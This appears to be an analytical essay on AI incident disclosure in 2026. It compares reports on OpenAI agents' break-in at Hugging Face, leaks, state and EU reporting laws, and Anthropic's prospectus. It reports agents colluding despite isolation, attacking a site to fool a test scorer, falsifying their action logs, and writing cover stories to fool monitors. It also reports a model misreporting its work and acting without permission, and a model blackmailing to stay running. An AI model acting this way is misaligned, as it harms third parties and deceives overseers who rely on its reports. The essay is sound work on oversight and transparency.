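Google's reason has some merit, because a company that announced every harmless error would make the serious ones harder to notice. But Google was the one that judged there was no harm, and it applied a rule that nobody outside the company knew about. One of Anthropic's three models also stopped after identifying its target as real, and Anthropic published that case anyway. Readers who compared the companies in August would therefore have thought that Google had no such incidents, when it only had a stricter test for announcing them.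 Google's silence also concealed the somewhat favourable fact that Gemini had stopped.

### Three accounts of the Hugging Face break-in

Three parties have published long reports on the Hugging Face break-in. Hugging Face issued its technical account in late July. OpenAI published a 37-page report on 26 August, the same day that two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research published a joint 91-page report.

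Hugging Face could describe what happened on its own machines. In *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, Forlini (2026) found that Hugging Face's report was notably more technical than OpenAI's and included lines of code and evidence from its systems. Adrien Carreira, who helped write the Hugging Face report, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously.

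The joint report could cover motives in more detail because it drew on about 1,300 transcripts that included the models' chains of thought. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted roughly 1,200 agents that had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 took part in the attack. They recognised that it was unethical and outside their task, but joined because they thought it would help the group cheat.

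OpenAI's report is the fullest source on what happened before the attack, the period that matters most for judging whether the company could have known sooner. According to the report, around 26 May an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security alert led staff to a cyber test in which agents were misusing an internal system, and the staff on call advised that the test need not stop. On 5 July another alert revealed that agents had gained administrator control of that system. OpenAI took the system offline, made changes, and resumed cyber tests on 7 July, the day before the events that led to the break-in began.

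Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) described this as a failure to act on several warnings. OpenAI conceded that, with hindsight, some of these signals could have triggered an earlier response. Readers have good reason to believe this admission, as they do the unflattering ones in system cards.

The joint report neither confirms nor disputes OpenAI's account of the missed warnings. OpenAI and the evaluators had agreed on seven questions about the agents' behaviour, and the evaluators looked almost entirely at data from 7 July onwards. Their scope excluded the May events, the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and the quality of its internal investigation. Although the two reports appeared on the same day, the evaluators did not see OpenAI's report before publication or check its claims. OpenAI is the only source for the missed warnings and for the claim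 that the monitoring it has since installed would have raised the alarm more than a day before the break-in.

The two reports differ on why the agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI wrote that the agents were trying to find or steal solutions to their test. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents could already produce the answers, and attacked mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could deceive it. OpenAI did acknowledge that models had tried to trick the scorer, but it described the attack itself mainly as a search for answers.

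The two accounts also describe the agents' tampering differently. OpenAI said that none of the attempts it had observed to falsify a record of actions had affected the logs its graders and monitors see. Wijk and colleagues found at least 96 transcripts in which an agent had made its record show something other than what it had done. These were small experiments. OpenAI's statement can be true only if its graders and monitors read different records from those the evaluators received.

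The evaluators' report has weaknesses apart from the edits that OpenAI requested. The transcripts were too long for three people to read, so the evaluators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They could not rule out that it had misled them, and they reported that it tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about.

Forlini noticed that OpenAI had left out the exact instructions it gave the agents. The joint report partly fills that gap by stating that OpenAI told each agent to use only one intended flaw and warned that other approaches would fail the test. Readers can therefore be fairly confident that OpenAI did not tell its agents to look for any way in, but they cannot judge whether the wording encouraged the agents to persist at all costs.

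### What outsiders found for themselves

Some agents left traces on public websites, which anyone could examine without a developer's permission. In September, four researchers reported that OpenAI's agents had spent weeks exchanging thousands of messages on public wikis. About a week later, three of them reported that OpenAI agents had attacked RubyGems, a public library of software, in May. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, then searched its records. According to Willison, it found test edits that appear to have started on 12 May, one day after the first edit in the researchers' report.

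One disclosure often led to another. Hugging Face's announcement gave OpenAI the rest of its evidence, OpenAI's admission led Anthropic to search its records, and the wiki report led Wikimedia to search its own. The first organisation to disclose an incident therefore did more for the public than its own report suggests. The rows of the table are also not independent, and if Hugging Face had not noticed the attack, the list might have been much shorter.

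Outsiders often cannot tell whose agents they have found. Transluce, a research lab, reported attempts to break into the website of Library and Archives Canada but could not confidently attribute them to OpenAI, according to Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026). OpenAI said it was reviewing the findings. Epoch AI had a similar problem in October, when about 40 agents probed its website for confidential information. Trajectory Labs, which was running the agents in an experiment, said they used Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but andreyex.ru's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт* reports that Epoch AI could not independently confirm this. The case shows that a developer may not be the first to know when a customer's agents misbehave.

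The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, was the quickest of the testers. By 5 August it had published a paper on tests it ran from 25 to 28 July, in which agents took unsanctioned action on the live internet in 19 of 122 attempts. It openly stated that it had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber safeguards. Eleven weeks later Anthropic added that its model Mythos 5 had been very hard to divert from the attack, even after the company told it that it was dealing with real people. This bears on how controllable the model is, and Anthropic had not disclosed it when the August paper came out.

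Leaks can also add details that a developer left out of its own disclosure. On 9 October Anthropic voluntarily described some of its agents' activity on other organisations' websites, without naming the sites. Two people with knowledge of the incidents told the New York Times that one was the US State Department's website, where the agents had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications.

### Incidents that nobody has revealed

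The table contains only incidents that someone noticed and published, and those are unlikely to be typical. Hugging Face caught its intruders partly because they were conspicuous, with more than 17,000 recorded actions, and because it used AI tools to detect anomalies. A smaller company might have missed a quieter attack, as two of the victims of Anthropic's models did. The delays for recent incidents also tend to look misleadingly short, because the table leaves out incidents that are not yet public. For example, an incident from September that takes a developer six months to find will not become public before March 2027.

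A lawsuit California filed against OpenAI in November suggests that the list is incomplete. YAC News' *California says OpenAI lost control of its AI agents* (2026) reports the state's allegation that OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing. OpenAI's page had listed 19 incidents a month earlier. The two figures may cover different kinds of event, because an agent can escape control without reaching anyone else's systems, and a lawsuit presents only one side's case. But if the state was counting the same kind of event, OpenAI's page had listed fewer than a quarter of them.

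Researchers could estimate the number of unknown incidents by comparing two independent searches, much as ecologists estimate how many fish are in a lake. Suppose developers' reviews find 20 incidents, outsiders find 10, and 5 appear on both lists. The developers found half of the outsiders' incidents, so they probably found about half of all incidents, which makes the total about 40. The two lists together contain 25, leaving about 15 that nobody has found. The true total would probably be higher, because both sides are more likely to find the same conspicuous incidents.

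To make this comparison, researchers would need to be able to tell when two reports describe the same event. They cannot do so if a developer leaves out the date or the website's name, as Meta and Anthropic each did in some disclosures. A developer could give these details in confidence to someone who compiles both lists. The public would then learn roughly how many incidents are missing without learning every victim's name.

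## What leaks and insider accounts add

Some details of the 2026 incidents came from anonymous sources, such as the two who told the New York Times that Anthropic's agents had submitted visa applications on a State Department website. Journalists call many such stories leaks, but inside information can reach a newspaper in several ways, and readers need to know which one before deciding how far to trust it.

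### Leaks, plants and what lies between

Someone who leaks information without authorisation risks being fired, which is some reason to take the claim seriously. But the source usually stays anonymous, so readers cannot judge what the source knows or wants.

A company can also give a story to a reporter deliberately. OpenAI "told Axios first" on 7 August that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI later confirmed the critical level, which was consistent with the story, but the story and the system card are not independent evidence because OpenAI was the source of both.

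Companies sometimes expose material by accident, for example by leaving a draft announcement on a public web page. Nobody selected the draft to persuade the public, although whoever finds it may publish only the most striking parts. The draft may also contain mistakes that the company would have corrected before publishing it.

Insiders can also speak openly under their own names, which lets readers look up their expertise and interests. In September, Anthropic's alignment lead, who works on making models behave as intended, wrote on X that "the speed of development is quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe" (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*). The post quoted an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, so it was less risky than contradicting him would have been.

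In *The Leaky Leviathan*, the legal scholar David Pozen (2013) examined why the US government condemns leaks but almost never punishes them. He counted roughly a dozen prosecutions for leaks to the media in the 96 years since the Espionage Act of 1917. Agencies rarely used internal discipline either, although it is easier and attracts less publicity than prosecution. When Pozen requested records of such discipline for suspected media leakers, the Departments of Energy, State and the Treasury and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission found none. He therefore thought the usual explanation, that leakers are hard to catch and a trial would reveal more secrets, was insufficient.

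He argues that senior officials tolerate leaks partly because they need cover for "plants", anonymous disclosures that the president or close advisers have approved. A plant lets the White House test an idea or take credit for a secret programme without answering questions about it, but it works only if readers are unsure who is behind it. Suppose 40 of 100 anonymous stories are plants and 60 are leaks. If the government deters 50 of the leaks, 40 of the remaining 50 stories (80%) are plants, and readers will start to treat anonymous stories as press releases.

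Pozen thinks most anonymous disclosures are neither clearly authorised nor clearly unauthorised, and calls these "pleaks". For example, an agency may let a senior official discuss a subject with a reporter without approving the particular remarks. To judge how much a disclosure resembles a plant (an authorised disclosure), Pozen considers how close the speaker is to the president, whether the president would want the information published, and whether the president would let such a person release it that way.

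Sagar (2013), in *Creaky Leviathan*, doubts that governments choose to tolerate the most damaging leaks. He gives more weight to legal and technological obstacles, and to a press and public that resist crackdowns. He also thinks well-informed observers can often recognise a planted leak by asking whose interests it serves. That test is useful even if Pozen is right about why governments tolerate leaks.

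Neither scholar was writing about companies, which can dismiss employees without a trial. OpenAI dismissed three in autumn 2026. By Pozen's reasoning, if a company deters most unauthorised leaks, the remaining anonymous stories look more like its own publicity. But an AI developer has less need to plant stories than the White House does, because it can usually publish its own test results when it likes.

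### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it. Employees who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Those who signed could not mention that the agreement existed. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had refused to sign, spoke about the agreement under his own name.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that the company had never taken back anyone's earned shares. He acknowledged that its exit documents had contained a provision allowing this, but said he had not known about it. Days later Piper published company documents, some with Altman's signature, that contained similar provisions. Readers could then compare his denial with the text, although a signature does not prove that he had read the clauses.

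OpenAI then told former employees that it would not cancel their shares, and released most of them from the promise. Within about a week, a named witness, documents and an admission from the company all supported the claim. Few later disclosures by AI insiders have had as much support.

The agreements also affect what outsiders can infer from the earlier silence of former staff. Suppose that half of departing employees have a serious safety concern, and that 40% of those would normally say so publicly. If ten leave and none complains, the chance that none of them had a concern rises from about 0.1% to about 0.9%, and the expected number with a concern falls from five to under four. If all ten signed a promise of silence and kept it, readers learn nothing from the lack of complaints. Within weeks of OpenAI's reversal, eleven of its current and former employees had signed the Right to Warn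 letter.

### The cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI was scrapping the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. OpenAI authorised at least part of this disclosure. The Journal's article, reprinted as Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, relies mainly on an interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. OpenAI also confirmed the decision that day, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026). The story looks more like a leak in Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, which noted that OpenAI had not immediately responded to Reuters' request for comment. Someone inside the company may have tipped off the Journal before Jain agreed to speak.

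Jain told the Journal that the model was worse than its predecessor in two ways. It was not always honest with users about what it had or had not done. It also pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes reached for outside tools or services when this might be unsafe. The trade-off, she said, is that a model that keeps stopping to ask permission may be too "lazy" to finish difficult work. GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than earlier models but fell short of OpenAI's safety standard.

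The article contains no test scores, so readers cannot tell how far short the model fell. Descriptions of its dishonesty also varied. The Journal reported "higher levels of deception" than in the predecessor, while Ray wrote of "high levels", which makes no comparison. Moon's (2026) headline, *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, gives the most alarming part of the explanation and also omits the comparison. OpenAI's own wording was much milder, and few readers would guess from it that the model had misreported its actions. In a statement quoted in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), the company said it wanted the model to be better at "how it communicates back to the user about the type of work it's done".

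By Sagar's test, the story served OpenAI's interests in some respects. One day before OpenAI's annual developer conference, it showed the company putting safety ahead of a product launch. Readers also learned that the shelved model was more capable than its predecessors and that OpenAI expected future models to be more capable still. But learning that the newest model had become less honest would not reassure a business choosing an AI agent.

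OpenAI also gave up the launch, which is better evidence of its concern than a statement would have been. Outsiders can't tell how much the company lost by this, because it released GPT-6.2 Astra only seven weeks later, on 17 November. They would need both models' scores on the same tests to judge whether OpenAI had fixed the problems in the newer model.

Developers usually publish system cards with the models they release, so the public may have learned more about GPT-6.1 Astra from the interview than it otherwise would have. The interview also showed that OpenAI's tests could stop a release.

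### More than two dozen unnamed sources

On 24 November Axios published Mills's report that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' most powerful unreleased models could be safely released. She cited more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates. They said the models had been difficult or impossible to control in some internal tests, and that the most advanced had hidden their reasoning or written a false "cover story" in their chain of thought to satisfy human monitors.

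The sources also described disagreements about what to do. Some insiders thought the problems could be fixed, while others wanted to stop training new models. Another proposal was to keep future frontier models inside the companies. Multiple employees thought executives no longer understood how serious the risks were, and people with direct knowledge feared that the executives would choose profits over safety.

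OpenAI answered that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company. It also said it had delayed the early training of a recent model to allow more security work. In these replies, neither company confirmed or denied that many of its staff were worried. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models* noted that Axios carried no response from executives to the specific charge that they would put profits first.

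Other evidence supports parts of the report. Anthropic had already disclosed its unreleased Model 2, and OpenAI had reported Astra's ability to evade monitors and GPT-6.1 Astra's dishonesty. These disclosures make it more plausible that other unreleased models behave deceptively, but they do not confirm that those models wrote cover stories or that anyone had found them impossible to control.

Axios attributed the claims to people, not documents, and did not identify the models involved or how often they misled their monitors. The sources came from inside and outside the companies, but Axios did not specify how many were employees, or how many knew about Anthropic and how many about OpenAI. The researcher Mills quotes at most length was predicting that models "actually smarter than us" would be able to trick people, not describing something a model had already done.

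The headline also went further than the article by calling the models "too powerful to ever release". Some of the insiders apparently thought the models were unsafe at the time but expected researchers to make them safe within a year.

### How much anonymous sources add

Many sources are much more persuasive than one, but only if they got their information independently. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that an unreleased model has a particular fault, and that a source is twice as likely to report the fault if it is real as if it is not. One source raises the chance to 33%, and five independent sources raise it to 89%. But if all five are repeating what the same colleague told them, the chance stays at 33%.

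Reporters can ask each source how they know, but readers usually see only the number of sources. Pozen mentions the criticism of Judith Miller, a New York Times reporter who uncritically relayed false claims about weapons of mass destruction in Iraq from well-placed White House sources. In the Axios case, a source who had read the test results would provide much stronger evidence about a model than one who had heard about them in a meeting, but the second source could be just as good for learning what employees believe.

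Even independent sources cannot show how common a view is if a reporter has sought out people who hold it. If the two companies had 5,000 employees between them, 25 sources would be 0.5% of the staff, and "many" could mean 100 people or 3,000. An anonymous survey of 400 randomly chosen employees would measure the share who hold the view to within about 5 percentage points, assuming they all answered honestly. Anthropic has informally polled its staff about how productive its models make them, so it could ask them about safety too.

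Press reports of specific events are easier to confirm than reports of employees' fears. Meta and Google acknowledged break-ins by their models after journalists approached them, just as OpenAI acknowledged its exit agreements. Reporters could ask whether the event had happened, and a false denial might have been exposed later. A company can answer a report about its employees' fears by describing its safety measures, as OpenAI did, without saying whether the report is accurate.

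These confirmed stories do not prove that most leaks are accurate. Newspapers discard tips they cannot support, and a company may leave a false story uncorrected to avoid revealing something else. A company's denial can also be wrong, and readers often have no more evidence for it than for the leak.

Leakers choose what to reveal, as developers do when they write system cards. An employee who wants a project stopped may mention the worst test and leave out the safeguard that prevented most of the failures. Someone on the losing side of an argument may present it as more one-sided than it was. Sources may also want to protect colleagues or influence a pending company decision.

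Leaks therefore deserve the same scrutiny as developers' documents. A source who claims that a model is uncontrollable should explain what happened when staff tried to control it, just as a developer should explain how it tested its safeguards. The source may have a better reason for leaving out details, since a date or the name of a test could reveal who spoke, but that does not make the claim more reliable.

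A reporter can sometimes reduce the problem by describing a document without publishing it, as Reuters did with an evaluator's contract. Readers then have to rely on the reporter's summary, but that summary is based on the document rather than on a source's memory.

### What insiders can reach

Despite these weaknesses, insiders can discuss subjects that official documents rarely cover. A risk report may describe an unreleased model, but it normally gives the company's conclusion, and readers can't tell whether the staff who tested the model agreed. If half of the testers thought the model was too dangerous to keep using, legislators and investors would want to know, even if the company had good reasons to disagree.

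Resignations are a public but ambiguous sign of disagreement, because people leave companies for many reasons. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) listed several people who had recently left OpenAI, including Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, and Sandhini Agarwal, who had led AI safety teams there. Andrew Freedman, who runs the nonprofit Fathom, argued that more researchers would have left if OpenAI had not paused some of its training in August, but he was making a prediction from outside the company. Insiders can explain why someone left, either openly or anonymously.

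Insiders may also notice a change before the company announces it. IBTimes UK quotes the AI commentator Andrew Curran, who wrote that attitudes among people he knew at the laboratories had begun to shift in June, five months before the Axios report. He was relying on his own contacts, so this is weak evidence of when the shift began. It still suggests that leaks can come late too, because employees may discuss a problem for months before any of them speaks to a reporter.

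Leaks and insider accounts would become more important if companies followed the proposal to keep their best models to themselves, because outsiders would have fewer system cards to read and fewer models to test. Business Today, summarising the Axios report, adds that researchers also see risks in internal testing and use. The Hugging Face break-in supports their view.

After Axios published its report, Representative Greg Casar of Texas said the public deserved to "hear directly from these employees". Direct testimony would let legislators ask what each person had seen and whether colleagues disagreed. It would also expose employees to retaliation, which is why they had spoken anonymously.

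### Alarm as advertising

Some sceptics suspect that warnings from AI insiders advertise the product, as some of the developers' own admissions do. The historian Lee Vinsel coined "criti-hype" in 2021 for criticism that accepts a technology company's exaggerated claims but presents them as dangers.

The content and timing of the Axios report fit this suspicion. It described the unreleased models as far more powerful than those on sale. In one of its examples, a mathematician had used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem more than 150 years old. Anthropic had just sold shares to the public, and OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. Employees who own shares would gain if the report impressed investors.

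Sources who wanted to advertise the models would have had little reason to say that executives might sacrifice safety for profit, or that companies should stop training new models. IBTimes UK, citing Yahoo Finance, reported that Anthropic's shares fell below their initial price for the first time on the morning Axios published its story. Share prices move for many reasons, so this is weak evidence that the story hurt the company, but it doesn't support the idea that the alarm was good publicity.

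Suspicion that a leak is advertising is strongest when the source praises a model's abilities and gives no details of its faults. A claim that a model is too intelligent to control could be an advertisement or a sincere warning. A claim that it lied about its actions in 30 of 100 tests would be much less flattering, and someone with access to the records could check it.

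## What governments require, and how much of it the public sees

Governments can require developers to hand over records that a leaker could only describe. Several began doing so in 2026, but much of this material goes to officials, who may never publish it.

### California

California's SB 53 applies to companies that have trained, or started training, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its heavier duties apply to large developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. According to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), a large developer must publish a safety framework and review it every year. Before releasing a new or substantially modified model, it must also publish a transparency report covering the model's abilities, limits and safety assessment results.

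Other material goes to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the office within 15 days of discovering it, and must report an imminent risk of death or serious injury to the authorities within 24 hours. Large developers must also send the office a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally.

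The public will not see those summaries, which cover the unreleased models that alarmed Axios's anonymous sources. The statute excerpt reproduced by CounselStack requires the office to receive the summaries confidentially. The bill text posted by the law firm Sidley Austin also exempts incident reports from the California Public Records Act, which lets anyone request state documents. Officials may share incident reports with the legislature, the governor or the federal government, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025).

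An incident report can also be short, probably no more than a paragraph. It must give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. By comparison, METR and Redwood Research took 91 pages to describe the Hugging Face break-in.

From 2027 the office will publish an annual summary of incidents, anonymised and aggregated. Without names or dates, readers will not be able to tell how many of the incidents were already public. Suppose the first summary covers 12 incidents and the public already knows of nine. If the 12 include all nine, three are new, but if the developers judged that none of the nine had to be reported, all 12 are new.

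### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident to the state's Department of Financial Services. Under the wording quoted by IRMI, an insurance research publisher, the report must include the same four items as California's. Large developers must also file a statement identifying themselves and, if they are closely held, their owners, according to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*.

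Illinois's SB 315 has the same 72-hour limit, which starts when the developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident occurred (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The deadline therefore does not limit how long a developer takes to notice an incident. Even if the intrusions by Anthropic's models had counted as critical incidents, a 72-hour rule would have required a report by 27 July, three days after Anthropic found them and the day it notified the victims anyway.

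Illinois is the only one of the three states to require outside audits. From January 2028, large developers must hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they follow their frameworks. According to a summary of the law by the technology supplier Carahsoft, the auditor cannot have a financial interest in the developer, and the developer must publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days. A developer with a vague framework will find the audit easier to pass.

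The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its developer trained it with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Developers of such models can sign the EU's code of practice to help show that they comply with the Act. Signatories give the European Commission's AI Office their full safety framework and a detailed report on each model. They need to publish only summaries, and only where these are necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. The summaries may leave out sensitive commercial information.

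The code's deadlines for reporting incidents depend on the harm. For example, a developer has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for these models by demanding documents and fining developers, including for misleading answers. But it must protect any trade secrets it receives, so a developer's answers may never reach the public.

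| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; audits from 2028 | August 2025; fines from August 2026 |
| What the public gets | Framework; report on each new model; yearly incident summary from 2027 | Framework; report on each new model | Framework; report on each new model; redacted audit | Summaries, where necessary |
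| What only officials get | Individual incident reports; summaries of risk from internal use | Individual incident reports; details of ownership | Individual incident reports; fuller audit material | Full framework and model reports; incident reports |
| Usual deadline for an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

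### Redactions and false statements

SB 53 lets a developer redact a published document to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The developer must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. Illinois also requires developers to keep unredacted information for five years, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

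These rules would help readers tell whether a redaction hides weapons instructions or a trade secret, because the developer has to give its reason. They do not provide for the independent expert review that Redwood Research proposed. But the developer must keep the full text, so an investigator with the legal power to demand it could check the redactions later.

California also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and large developers may not make such statements about whether they follow their frameworks. The ban can cover statements outside the documents that SB 53 requires, such as those in a voluntary risk report. It exempts good-faith statements that were reasonable in the circumstances.

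That exemption would probably protect a statement like the one in Anthropic's August report that AI had sped up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". The statement matched the company's central estimate, and METR agreed that the catastrophic risk was low. Regulators could much more easily punish an invented test result than a true statement that leaves out the doubts.

The penalties are also small for companies of this size. Anthropic's revenue in the year to September 2026 was about $35 billion, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. California can fine a company at most $1 million per violation, which Anthropic took in about every 15 minutes at that rate. A European fine of 3% of the same revenue would be about $1 billion. A state penalty could still hurt a company by showing customers and investors that it had lied.

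### Did OpenAI have to report the Hugging Face break-in?

SB 53 defines four kinds of critical incident, and the break-in at Hugging Face does not clearly fit any of them.

Stealing or tampering with a model's weights counts if it causes death or injury, but OpenAI's agents did neither. Harm from a catastrophic risk counts, but the law reserves that term for events that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. Loss of control over a model counts if someone dies or is hurt. OpenAI lost control of its agents, but nobody was hurt.

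The remaining possibility is that a model deceived its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception must also show a materially higher catastrophic risk, and it does not count if it happened in an evaluation designed to produce it. The agents had exchanged messages despite OpenAI's attempt to isolate them, and some had experimented with falsifying the records of their actions. They did this during a hacking test, but the test was designed to see whether they could exploit a particular flaw, not to produce deception, so the exception for evaluations probably does not apply.

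The hardest question is whether this behaviour showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. One expert might say it obviously did, because hundreds of agents cooperated in an attack they recognised as unethical, while another might point out that the agents were trying to cheat on a test and did limited damage. OpenAI would make the first judgement itself, and if it decided it had nothing to report, officials might never learn that it had considered the question.

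A duty to report would have made little difference to when the public heard about the break-in. OpenAI identified its agents on 20 July and admitted responsibility on 21 July, two weeks before the 15-day limit would have expired on 4 August. The duty might have mattered more for the unauthorised activity that OpenAI staff saw around 26 May. If the company had treated that activity as a critical incident, it would have had to tell California by about 10 June, a month before the attack.

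In August OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law, which it had once opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). It wanted the law to require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. This description closely matches the Hugging Face break-in. But the passage quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* concerns monitoring and security, and would not by itself require OpenAI to publish what it found.

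New York and Illinois give developers less time to report incidents, but Arnold and Llerena found that the two states' definitions leave much the same gap. A shorter deadline does not help if a developer can reasonably conclude that the law does not cover an incident.

### One developer before and after the law

Anthropic's documents provide a rough test of whether SB 53 has given the public more information. The company published the system card describing Claude Opus 4's blackmail in May 2025, when no such law was in force. It published its pilot report on the risk of sabotage by its models that October, a month after California's governor signed SB 53 but before the law took effect.

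Anthropic's first full risk report followed in February 2026, a month after the law took effect. Its contents page lists a long chapter on sabotage, with sections on experience with earlier models, tests of the model's behaviour, and whether the model could have undermined those tests. The pilot already contained a detailed argument about the same danger. The new report covered more kinds of risk, but Anthropic's revised policy, which took effect that month, also called for reports of this kind.

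SB 53 therefore seems to have had little effect on how much Anthropic published. The company was already publishing more than the law requires, and it still does. For example, SB 53 did not require it to tell the public about Model 2. The law may have made it harder for Anthropic to stop publishing, since the company would now have to publish at least the legal minimum even if its policy changed.

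The effect should be larger for developers that were publishing less. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before publishing its report, and xAI did the same with Grok 4. A large developer that did this now with a model covered by SB 53 would be breaking the law. But outsiders may not know whether the law covers a particular model, because coverage depends on how much computing power was used to train it, which developers often keep secret. If OpenAI released another model like GPT-4.1 without a system card, readers might not be able to tell whether the omission was illegal.

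More documentation does not necessarily give readers more information. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework probably would not exist without the new legal duties, but it describes procedures, and readers still have to look in the system cards for test results.

Much also depends on how officials use their powers. California's Office of Emergency Services, for instance, could reduce its yearly incident summary under SB 53 to a single number or, more usefully, break incidents down by type of failure. Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify* that how California implements the law will affect how other states and countries govern AI.

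### Employees who want to warn officials

SB 53 protects some of the employees who might know that a developer's published account is wrong. It covers staff responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. An employer may not punish them for telling the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company about a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. They can sue an employer that does.

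This protection may not cover an engineer from another team who overhears something alarming, and it would not cover a safety researcher who goes to a journalist, as Axios's sources did. California therefore encourages employees to tell people who can investigate, but does not protect them if they tell the public. One advantage is that an official can ask for the test records and hear the company's side before anyone publishes an allegation, but the public may never learn that an employee reported a concern.

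New York's law has no whistleblower provisions, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Illinois requires large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel, update the employee who made a report every month, and send their officers and directors a summary every quarter. Employees can also call a hotline run by the state attorney general. The quarterly summaries make it harder for directors to claim later that they weren't told about a problem.

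### What Britain's testers published

The UK AI Security Institute can publish findings that a model's developer has not disclosed. In its July tests, agents took unsanctioned action online in 19 of 122 attempts (about 16%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 10% to 23%). The behaviour was common in these conditions, but the agents ran without the developers' cyber safeguards, so the result is weak evidence about ordinary use. The institute's August paper did not include how hard Mythos 5 was to stop, which Anthropic disclosed only in October.

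The institute depends on developers for early access to their models, and no law requires them to provide it, so it has a reason to be tactful, as METR does. It can also share findings privately with a developer or other parts of government, sometimes for good reasons such as keeping an attack method secret. Readers can't tell how many of its tests never reach a public report, so they can't assume its publications are a complete or random sample of its findings.

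### Courts and legislatures

A lawsuit can reveal facts that no safety document contains. Each side can usually demand the other's internal records, so California's case against OpenAI may eventually show what the state counted as a loss of control when it alleged more than 80 of them. But a judge can seal evidence to protect trade secrets, and a settlement could end the case before much of the evidence becomes public.

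Legislative hearings are quicker but depend on who agrees to speak. William Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher, told a US Senate subcommittee in September 2024 that for long periods he and hundreds of other engineers could have bypassed the company's access controls and stolen its most advanced models, including GPT-4. Outsiders could not have found such a weakness by testing the public product. Saunders testified under his own name, so senators could question him, but they had only one person's account of a company he had left.

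### Anthropic's prospectus

The most heavily regulated account of an AI developer's risks is probably Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed on 26 October before selling shares to the public. Investors can sue if a registration statement misstates something important to them or omits a fact they needed to avoid being misled. If they sue the company itself, they generally don't have to prove that it meant to deceive them.

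Investors' claims over a hidden safety failure could far exceed the state penalties. Anthropic (2026) priced 980 million shares at $83 each, about $81 billion in total. If the company had hidden a safety failure and the share price later fell 10% on the news, buyers could claim about $8 billion, roughly 8,000 times California's maximum penalty for one violation.

Anthropic used 93 of the 335 pages in its prospectus to describe risks, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. SpaceX used 38 of more than 250. Anthropic told investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and that progress might outpace the company's ability to evaluate and safeguard new models.

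These are serious statements, but on several subjects Anthropic's own safety documents are more specific:

| Subject | What the prospectus told investors | What Anthropic disclosed elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Blackmail | Models could use it to keep themselves running | Claude Opus 4 did so in 84% of runs of one version of a test |
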